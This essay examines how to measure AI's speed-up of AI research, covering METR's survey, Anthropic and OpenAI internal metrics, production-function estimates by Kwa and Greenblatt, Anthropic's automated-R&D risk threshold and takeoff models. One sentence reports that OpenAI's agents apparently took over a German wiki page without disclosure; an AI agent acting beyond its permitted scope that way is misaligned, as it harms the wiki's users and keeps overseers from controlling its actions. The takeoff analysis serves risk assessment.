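Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much faster AI made their work and how much more value they produced because of it, defining value as whatever they, their team or their managers would find valuable. The median answer for speed was 3 times, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

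The time AI saves and the value it adds can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher needs a 40-hour week to finish an analysis without AI but only 20 hours with it. No other analysis is ready to start, so the researcher spends the remaining 20 hours using AI to build an interactive dashboard, which would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 140 hours without AI, or 3.5 times as long. But if the dashboard is worth only a fifth as much as the analysis, the researcher has produced only 1.2 times as much value as without AI.

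People often seem to use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, staff estimated that they would not have done 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work without Claude, and gave dashboards as an example. The March 2026 poll partly excluded such work by asking about projects people would have worked on anyway.

Value is closer to what matters for progress, but people find it harder to estimate. METR asked respondents how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. METR meant the two questions to give roughly equivalent answers. For example, someone who would have needed two months to match one month's work should answer one half to the second question. The answers didn't match in this way, and METR calls the discrepancy meaningful.

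METR also had reason to think some answers were too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and is confident both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

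The sample may also have been unusual. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, while METR's staff and their contacts replied much more often. People who are enthusiastic about AI might be more willing to answer a long survey about it, although METR paid about 70 percent of the participants, which should have attracted some less enthusiastic people.

As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29 percent of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence because employers receive most of the value of their employees' work, so what employees would pay for AI is a poor measure of how much more they produce with it. The question was also hypothetical, and METR suggests that a future survey take AI away from some participants.

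Respondents put their value gain at 2 times for March 2026. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 from memory and guessed 2.5 times for March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether their predictions match what they later report.

METR's results are compatible with Anthropic's fourfold figure, because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and answered a different question. Asking both groups the same question would make the comparison much more informative, and METR recommends that AI companies do this. It also suggests asking managers, who may judge an employee's gains more accurately than the employee does.

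### Could Claude replace a researcher?

Anthropic also uses surveys to decide whether its models are dangerous. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The question was about what the model could do, not what it had contributed, so the answers don't measure any of the four quantities.

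Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought the model met this standard. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objected that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45 percent, and a 45 percent chance would be a poor basis for calling the risk very low.

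Five of the 16 had given a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant and reported that, on reflection, they didn't think the model met the standard. It didn't contact the other 11, so the follow-up could lower the estimate of the model's abilities but not raise it. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for counting this as a no. METR also worried about the wording, because Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling out a higher risk level and asked them about abilities "we don't expect to see".

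METR criticized the survey as evidence but agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests and on months of use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic repeated the survey for Mythos Preview with 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This time Anthropic didn't follow up, though it suspected follow-up would have lowered the numbers.

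Which result a company would prefer depends on what the survey is for. A high uplift figure makes Claude look like a good product. But if a survey found that Claude could replace researchers, Anthropic might have to adopt stricter and more expensive safeguards. We therefore can't correct for self-interest by lowering every figure a company publishes.

Anthropic also investigated several claims from staff that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution in their first weeks of using it. Each contribution was real, but smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These investigations are better evidence of who did what than a poll, because someone checked the claims. However, Anthropic checked only what staff had claimed, so it may have missed contributions that nobody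 noticed. METR (2026) similarly notes that reports of AI's contributions to AI research favour successes, and that it is hard to judge the size of these contributions relative to human effort.

### Code written by Claude

Usage logs don't depend on anyone's memory or self-assessment, but they record activity rather than its value. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

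This figure measures AI's share of the work in lines of code, so wordy code can inflate it. Suppose people and Claude each write 100 functions, but people use 20 lines per function and Claude uses 50. Claude has then written half of the functions but 71 percent of the lines.

On the other hand, Anthropic thinks 80 percent is a conservative count, because its system doesn't recognize all of Claude's code and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools. Its other main figure, that the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, supports this. If 20 percent of that code wasn't Claude's, that portion alone would be 1.6 times the typical engineer's entire daily output in 2024 (8 × 0.2). Engineers seem unlikely to have written more code by hand once they had an agent to do it for them, so Claude's true share was probably higher than 80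 percent.

The eightfold increase comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The comparison is still fairly convincing evidence that AI increased the amount of code, since output per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code itself. Something else could have raised output a little, but hardly eightfold. However, more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress, and Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Its staff's estimate for March was only half as large.

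Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job, so AI's contribution was a more reliable product rather than four years of saved labour. It is unclear how much that added reliability is worth.

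More code also takes more work to review, and human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. Anthropic found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website.

In Anthropic's logs, Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. But another copy of Claude judges this, and it may miss the same errors as the first. Employees also choose which tasks to give Claude, so if they learn to avoid the ones it fails at, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same.

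### Choosing the next step

Much of research is deciding what to try next, which counts of code don't measure. Anthropic therefore tested whether Claude could make such decisions better than its researchers. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers had used Claude Code to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. From these it picked 129 moments when the researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction before returning to a useful one.

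Anthropic then gave various Claude models the record of the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

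Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. A weaker chess player could likewise improve on many of a grandmaster's worst moves.

Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been good, and the models won only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose that one research decision in ten is a detour, and that Mythos Preview wins 64 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. It would then suggest the better move in about 24 percent of all decisions. It would reach half only if about two-thirds of all decisions were detours.

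The judge's hindsight may also favour the models. The judge had evidence that the researcher's choice had led nowhere, but no evidence of how the model's suggestion would have turned out, because nobody had tried it. A judge that is itself a Claude model may also be biased towards the kind of suggestion that Claude models make.

Anthropic presents the test mainly as a way to compare its models, and the test is much better suited to that. Every model was tested on the same 129 moments, so the choice of moments can't explain why one did better than another. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The newer model is probably better at this task, but how much better is uncertain.

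The test measures a potential contribution. Since no researcher saw the suggestions at the time, they didn't speed up any of the research.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described a similar situation at OpenAI. The company said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set the goal and measured whether it had met it.

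By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, and each member of the top tenth was using more than $7,000 worth. These amounts are what an outside customer would have paid, not what the agents cost OpenAI to run. They measure how involved agents were in the work, and they show that at least half of the organization was using agents heavily. But they would be just as high if every attempt had failed, and they would fall if OpenAI cut its prices.

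The most widely quoted figure is that OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the time that all agents spend running, including subagents (agents that other agents start), and dividing it by eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 workdays is 24.8 agent-hours, which can come from several agents running at once. If a researcher has six agents look for the same bug for four hours, and one of them finds it, that counts as three agent-workdays.

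Agents account for about three-quarters of the workdays (3.1 / 4.1), but this would be AI's share of the research only if an hour of an agent's time were worth as much as an hour of a person's. An agent may do in ten minutes what takes a person a day, or spend a day on something a person would have known not to try. If a new model did the same tasks in half the time, agent-workdays would fall by half, lowering AI's measured share even though the agents had become more useful.

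Agent use also varies widely between people, which the average doesn't show. In a separate analysis of its coding agent Codex, OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the top 1 percent of the company's daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day. One such user and a colleague who runs no agents would average more than 30 agent-hours a day, above the 24.8 hours for the research organization.

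OpenAI has a commercial interest in these numbers. Its essay *The work now within reach*, about what businesses can do with AI, repeats the 3.1 figure as an example of how agents make more work worth doing. OpenAI says it published its research figures to inform the public and encourage other companies to do the same, but a company that publishes voluntarily can also leave things out. Fortune (2026) reported that evidence had emerged a few days earlier that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it.

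### Experiments, planning and human help

The number of experiments researchers run is a closer measure of research progress than the number of hours agents run. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more per person, on average, than in any earlier month since the company began tracking this in January 2025. This average rose as researchers used Codex more. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a lot over that period, and more computing power lets researchers run more experiments even without AI's help.

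Suppose a researcher ran 10 experiments a month in 2025 and 20 a month in 2026, while the computing power per researcher doubled. The extra computing power might explain the whole increase, in which case AI made no difference. Or the researcher might have been too busy writing code to use the extra computing power, in which case the additional 10 experiments would not have been possible without AI. We can't tell which is right from the totals without knowing whether the researcher was limited by computing power or by time to write code.

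If agents make experiments easy to set up, researchers will try ideas they would previously have dismissed as not worth the effort. Some of these ideas will work, but the average experiment may be less useful. Some experiments also serve purposes other than making AI more capable. For about two weeks in July and August, runs testing new safety and security measures used most of the computing power in one class of OpenAI's training experiments.

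OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI. Between January and August 2026, output grew in every category. Code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring training runs grew notably after that. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

Planning's small share of output fits other evidence that people still set the direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. But OpenAI measures output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces, and a plan needs far fewer of them than a program. One good paragraph on which experiment to run might contribute more than 10,000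 lines of code. The share of tokens therefore understates AI's part in planning if researchers often ask agents for advice and follow it.

Some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence comes from how often its researchers ask colleagues for technical help. They now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for getting support from other teams. As far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved those questions to another channel staffed by people. Several teams also held office hours to help with experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This evidence doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity, and wordy code can't inflate it. It suggests that agents have taken over a task that used to occupy skilled people, though it doesn't show how much time those people saved or how they used it.

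From January to July, agents' success rates on the tasks researchers gave them also generally rose, for easy and hard tasks alike. An AI system judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often on tasks that are hard to evaluate, leaving those tasks out overstates their success rate.

People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention might be a brief reminder or the idea that solved the problem, so we can't infer from this how much of the work AI did. We also can't compare OpenAI's success rates with Anthropic's, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even if a person had to step in, while Anthropic excludes sessions that needed corrections.

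OpenAI itself warns that research as a whole is probably not speeding up by as much as these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become bottlenecks.

### Anthropic's later assessments

Anthropic has also tried to estimate the overall effect of AI assistance on its own AI research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that this research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but probably not yet twice as fast. This estimate concerns the rate of progress, which is the hardest of the four quantities to measure.

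In September, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it still had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. It also said its models played a key part in maintaining the current pace, which suggests that research would have slowed without them. AI's counterfactual contribution could therefore be substantial even if Anthropic is moving no faster than before.

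Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic considered many of its internal indicators too sensitive to include in the public version of the August report. Anthropic says the indicators lag, so it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration.

The September system card describes one internal test, CoBench, that contrasts usefully with the 129 research sessions. A model receives Anthropic's code, logs and internal messages as they stood at some past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Because the engineers solved every problem on the test, the model's results aren't inflated by selecting problems where people failed. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

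Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5 on this test, although Anthropic had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so either the test missed something or the impression was wrong. METR, which assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, expected it to give a larger uplift than Mythos Preview had. But METR also suspected that the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview was too high, and it gave no estimate of its own for either model.

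## From faster researchers to faster progress

The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported is compatible with the company's estimate that its progress multiplier was below 2. AI speeds up some research work much less than it speeds up coding, experiments need computing power, and some AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than from research. To turn an uplift into a progress multiplier, we have to allow for each of these, and how much to allow is partly a guess.

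### Fixed bottlenecks

If AI makes coding eight times as fast for a researcher who spends half of a 40-hour week on it, the same work takes 22.5 hours (2.5 + 20), an overall speed-up of 1.8. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the other 20 hours would remain, so the researcher could never be more than twice as fast. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *g* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is:

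1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*g*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Once coding is eight times as fast, making it 80 times as fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to just under 2. Making the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast instead would raise it to 2.2.

The limit of 2 depends on the assumption that research always needs coding and other work in the same proportions. In practice, a researcher can often replace some of one with more of the other. For example, a researcher who might spend two days thinking about which of five ideas is the most promising, because code takes so long to write, may find it quicker to try all five once coding is faster.

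### Two production functions

Economists describe such trade-offs with production functions. One of the simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

*Y* = *C*^β × *N*^(1 − β)

Here *Y* is research output, *C* is the amount of code, and *N* is the amount of everything else a researcher produces, such as plans, analyses and decisions. Each is a multiple of its level before AI. The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so 100 times as much code raises output tenfold. Output has no ceiling, but each doubling of code raises it by only 41 percent.

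Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular answer to how easily code can replace other work. The CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") leaves this open:

*Y* = (β × *C*^ρ + (1 − β) × *N*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, research needs the two inputs in fixed proportions, as in the example with a limit of 2. At σ = 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, a large amount of code can make up for a shortage of other work.

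### Kwa's calculation

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used these functions to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic from the company's report that code output per person had risen eightfold. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI didn't speed up anything else. Under Cobb-Douglas, the uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This answer hardly depends on the elasticity. The table shows Kwa's results for different elasticities, with time shares converted to hours in a 40-hour week.

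| Elasticity (σ) | Speed-up in coding | Hours spent coding | Hours spent on other work | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 1.4 | 38.6 | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23× | 7 | 33 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8× | 20 | 20 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 33 | 7 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 38 | 2 | 3.07 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend most of the time they save on other work. They code for only 7 hours a week, so to produce eight times as much code they must be coding 23 times as fast. At an elasticity of 2, code can replace much of the other work, so they code for 33 hours and need to be only 4.8 times as fast. Research output rises by about the same amount in both cases, because the larger speed-up is in a less useful activity.

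Kwa's estimate would have depended heavily on the elasticity if it had been based on how much faster coding had become instead of how much more code people produced. With coding eight times as fast, the uplift is 2.2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5 at an elasticity of 2. Kwa therefore prefers to measure code output, which also reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

The narrow range is partly luck. The elasticity barely affects the uplift when output has risen about 7.4-fold (*e*²), which is close to the 8-fold rise in code output. If code output had risen 30-fold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8.5 at an elasticity of 2. The method will become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

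Kwa's result depends much more on the share of time spent coding. Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30 percent before AI, and 4.3 if it was 70 percent. Kwa chose 50 percent because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked.

The calculation is also some evidence against a strict bottleneck. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who used their time well would never produce more than twice as much code as before, let alone eight times as much, because they couldn't use the rest. Kwa thinks coding is less than 23 times as fast and Anthropic's staff still spend more than 17 percent of their time on it, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. But this argument only works if the extra code is useful.

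### Wordy and low-value code

AI may write more lines than a person would to do the same job. In METR's trial of early 2025, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by that factor, its real output has increased about 4.4 times rather than 8, which lowers the uplift to about 2.1.

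AI probably also speeds up the writing of low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speed-up for high-stakes code is only the cube root of that for low-stakes code. If researchers had divided their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in output would mean that they write low-stakes code 23 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then 2.5. For other plausible divisions it ranges from 2.3 to 2.7, and also correcting for wordiness lowers this to between 1.8 and 2.1.

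Some of the new code may be barely worth having. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Writing such code can still be sensible. If AI makes a certain kind of code 25 times as fast to write, an hour with AI produces what would have taken 25 hours by hand, which is worthwhile even if each of those hours is worth only 4 percent as much as an hour of important coding. But the extra code then adds far less to research than the same amount of important code would. People may also write code because AI has made it more fun, in which case the code could be worth even less.

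Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. One of them, Nate Rush, finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to relying so much on a single measure. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Under Cobb-Douglas, that implies only a 1.6-fold uplift.

Kwa's best reply to the concern that AI writes wordier code is that AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times and 8 times the old level over the next two quarters. A switch from human to AI style can't explain much of that later rise, since most of the switch had already happened. This is a good argument, although Kwa concedes that code could become more bloated as people stop reading it. It also doesn't address Rush's point about low-value code,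 which people are likely to write more of as coding gets easier.

AI may also help with work other than coding, which would raise the estimate. If it makes everything except coding 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa thinks the uplift from coding agents alone is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. This estimate covers the people who write Anthropic's code, some of whom work on products. If AI helps product engineers much more than researchers, AI research has sped up by less than the estimate suggests.

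### Adding computing power

Research needs computing power as well as people. Anthropic notes that researchers have to test promising ideas at scale, so if a company's staff come up with ideas four times as fast, those ideas may just wait longer for chips to test them on.

Ryan Greenblatt's formula at Redwood Research treats this as another Cobb-Douglas function:

Speed of research = *L*^0.55 × *K*^0.45

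Here *L* is researcher uplift and *K* is the increase in computing power for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so if both inputs double, research goes twice as fast. If only the researchers become twice as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46.

Kwa's uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt is unsure about the exponents and considers 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible. An exponent of 0.7 would lower the uplift needed for doubling to 2.7, which Kwa's 2.83 exceeds, and an exponent of 0.3 would raise it to 10.

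### Research progress and overall progress

Even research that goes twice as fast doesn't double the pace of AI progress. Companies also improve their models by using more computing power to train them, and faster researchers don't give a company more chips. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If only the first part speeds up, then:

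Progress multiplier = 2/3 × speed of research + 1/3

The table applies both formulas to several estimates of uplift.

| Researcher uplift | Speed of research | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Mythos Preview) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's Cobb-Douglas result) | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.67 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 2.14 | 1.76 |
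| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Each step from faster researchers to faster progress removes part of the gain. Anthropic's staff estimate of 4 leads to a multiplier of about 1.76, which is consistent with the company's statement that it was below 2. Kwa and Greenblatt disagree a good deal about uplift, but their multipliers, 1.44 and 1.18, are closer together.

Greenblatt had made a similar estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, guessing that AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall figure is lower because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. With an uplift of 4, raising that last share from 60 to 80 percent would raise the multiplier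 from 1.7 to 1.9.

### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between research progress and overall progress affects when a company should take extra precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic intends the threshold to detect a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, before the acceleration becomes extreme.

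Only acceleration caused by AI counts towards the doubling. A company could also move faster by hiring more people or buying more chips, and Anthropic doesn't want that to trigger the threshold. This makes the threshold harder to assess, because the company has to estimate how fast it would be moving without AI.

In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would take an uplift of about 40, much higher than Greenblatt's 5.3. Greenblatt understands the model of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, to require about 8. Anthropic hasn't published the formula behind its figure, but we can work out what each figure would imply if the rest of Greenblatt's calculation were right.

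| Source of the figure | Uplift needed to double progress | Implied exponent for labour | Multiplier at an uplift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3 | 0.55 | 1.76 |
| AI Futures Project, according to Greenblatt | 8 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| Anthropic | 40 | 0.25 | 1.27 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic would have thought AI was speeding up its progress by roughly a quarter, even though its staff reported a fourfold uplift. Greenblatt suspects the survey answers didn't correspond to any precise notion of uplift. If so, Anthropic may simply have expected its staff to report a 40-fold uplift by the time progress had actually doubled.

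In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the acceleration was still "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its pace. It added that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement, as one would expect if judgement had become a bottleneck. Anthropic repeated its conclusion about the doubling in August, but SiliconANGLE reported that it was "less confident in this assessment". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), this was because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

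The latest evidence is an independent analysis published in November, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the news agency AP (2026). This figure differs from the doubling in Anthropic's policy because it includes any gains from additional staff and chips and leaves out whatever AI was already contributing a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

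Kwa points out that a threshold that counts only AI's contribution could miss a very large acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's computing power grows eightfold in two years, while researcher uplift rises to 3.5. The extra computing power multiplies research effort by 2.5 (8^0.45), and the uplift multiplies it by 2, for a total of 5.1. By Kwa's calculation, AI's contribution would only just reach the threshold. Progress itself might speed up by less than 5.1 times, because improvements tend to get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

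### Takeoff models

Takeoff models repeat this calculation for each new generation of AI. Better AI raises researcher uplift, which raises the progress multiplier, so the next generation arrives sooner. For example, three successive generations that would each take 12 months to develop without AI would take 10, 8 and 6 months if the multipliers were 1.2, 1.5 and 2. The third would then arrive after two years instead of three.

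Greenblatt describes the formulas above as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, with somewhat different constants. In such a model, a high measured uplift shortens forecasts partly because AI speeds up the remaining work. But Greenblatt says this speedup accounts for very little of how much a true fourfold uplift would shorten the forecast for automated coding. The main reason the forecast would shorten is that models capable of such an uplift must already be closer to full automation than Greenblatt had thought.

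Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether each doubling of the total research done so far more than doubles how much AI software can do with a given amount of computing power.

To see why doubling is the dividing line, suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month on the same chips. Suppose also that the next doubling of total research input takes 12 months. The doubling after that requires twice as much research. For simplicity, assume the software improves only at the end of each doubling.

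| Effect of each doubling of research input | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software becomes 1.5 times as good | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months |
| Software becomes twice as good | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Software becomes three times as good | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. In the first row, progress slows even though AI does all the work, so full automation is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

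To tell which row is right, we need to know how fast research input grew, including the computing power used for experiments, as well as how fast software improved. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If total research input doubled each year over the same period, each doubling made software about six times as good, well above the dividing line. If research input grew eightfold each year, which is three doublings, each doubling made software only about 1.8 times as good.

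### The compute bottleneck

The table above leaves out the computing power that experiments need. If we add Greenblatt's exponents and keep the number of chips fixed, software three times as good makes research only 1.8 times as fast (3^0.55), and the second doubling takes 13 months instead of 8. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each doubling of research input would have to make software more than 3.5 times as good, rather than twice.

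Computing power could be an even tighter constraint. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that computing power and METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. In their model, better algorithms come from spending on computing power, so they conclude that if growth in computing power slows, growth in the time horizon will slow in proportion.

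The model rules out a "software-only singularity", a runaway improvement in AI without more hardware, but only because of how it represents algorithmic progress. The result therefore isn't independent evidence that such a runaway is impossible. AI companies also hired many more researchers between 2019 and 2025. A model in which researchers produced the better algorithms might fit the data from those years about as well, because hardware and the number of researchers grew together.

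Greenblatt thinks the relation between labour and computing power is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a CES function with a low elasticity. The choice makes little difference at today's uplifts. With an uplift of 2.83, Cobb-Douglas makes research 1.77 times as fast, while a CES function with an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights makes it 1.55 times as fast. With an uplift of 30, the figures are 6.5 and 2.1. In the CES case, even infinitely fast researchers could make research only 2.2 times as fast (1/0.45). The progress multiplier would never exceed about 1.8, so AI could never double the pace of progress just by speeding up researchers.

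We therefore can't learn much about who is right from today's laboratories. An error of 10 or 15 percent in measuring the speed of research would hide the difference between the two functions at an uplift of 2.83, and the actual uncertainty is much larger. Kwa's argument for an elasticity of at least 0.5 doesn't help either, because it concerns how well code can replace a researcher's other work, not how well researchers can replace chips. Greenblatt proposes the exponents only for increases below about 30-fold, and warns that the relation might be quite different beyond that.

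One reason to doubt a hard limit is that better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that kind. This helps less if researchers need to test their ideas on the largest models, which keep growing. Researchers with more time can also choose their experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. If a quarter of a company's experiments fail because of avoidable mistakes, preventing those mistakes would yield a third more useful experiments from the same chips. Choosing better experiments could yield far more, but it requires judgement, where Anthropic had seen the least acceleration.

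### Measured and assumed values

Few of the numbers in these calculations are measurements.

| Quantity | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in code per person at Anthropic | 8 times | Measured by the company, in lines of code |
| Extra lines AI writes for the same job | 1.22 to 2.57 times | Measured in early 2025 on ten developers outside Anthropic |
| Share of time spent coding before AI | 50% | Assumed, after informally asking people |
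| Value of the additional code | Varies | Assumed |
| Elasticity between coding and other work | 0.5 to 2 | Assumed, but hardly matters at an eightfold increase |
| Exponents for labour and computing power | 0.55 and 0.45 | Greenblatt's guess |
| Elasticity between labour and computing power | 1 | Assumed |
| Share of progress due to better algorithms | Two-thirds | Greenblatt's guess |
| Yearly gain in software efficiency | 6 times | Estimated from benchmark scores and training compute |
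| Software gain per doubling of research input | More or less than 2 times | Depends on uncertain estimates of past research input |

AI companies could replace some of these assumptions with data. Anthropic could check how its researchers divide their time and how many lines of code they need for a given function. The exponents are harder to estimate, because a company would have to vary its researchers' access to AI and to computing power separately and measure how much each changed the results. The elasticity between labour and computing power matters most at uplifts no company has yet reported, so forecasters may have to guess it until takeoff has begun.

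## Whether the pace of AI progress has changed

Inferring the pace of progress from researcher uplift requires a series of guesses, but we can also measure the pace directly. If AI is contributing a lot to AI research, AI systems should be improving faster than growth in staff and computing power can explain. Testing this requires a measure of capability that stays comparable for years and an estimate of how fast AI would have improved without its help.

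### One scale for many benchmarks

No single benchmark stays useful long enough to show whether the pace of AI progress has changed. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test on which GPT-2 scored 32 percent, GPT-4 86 percent in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent.

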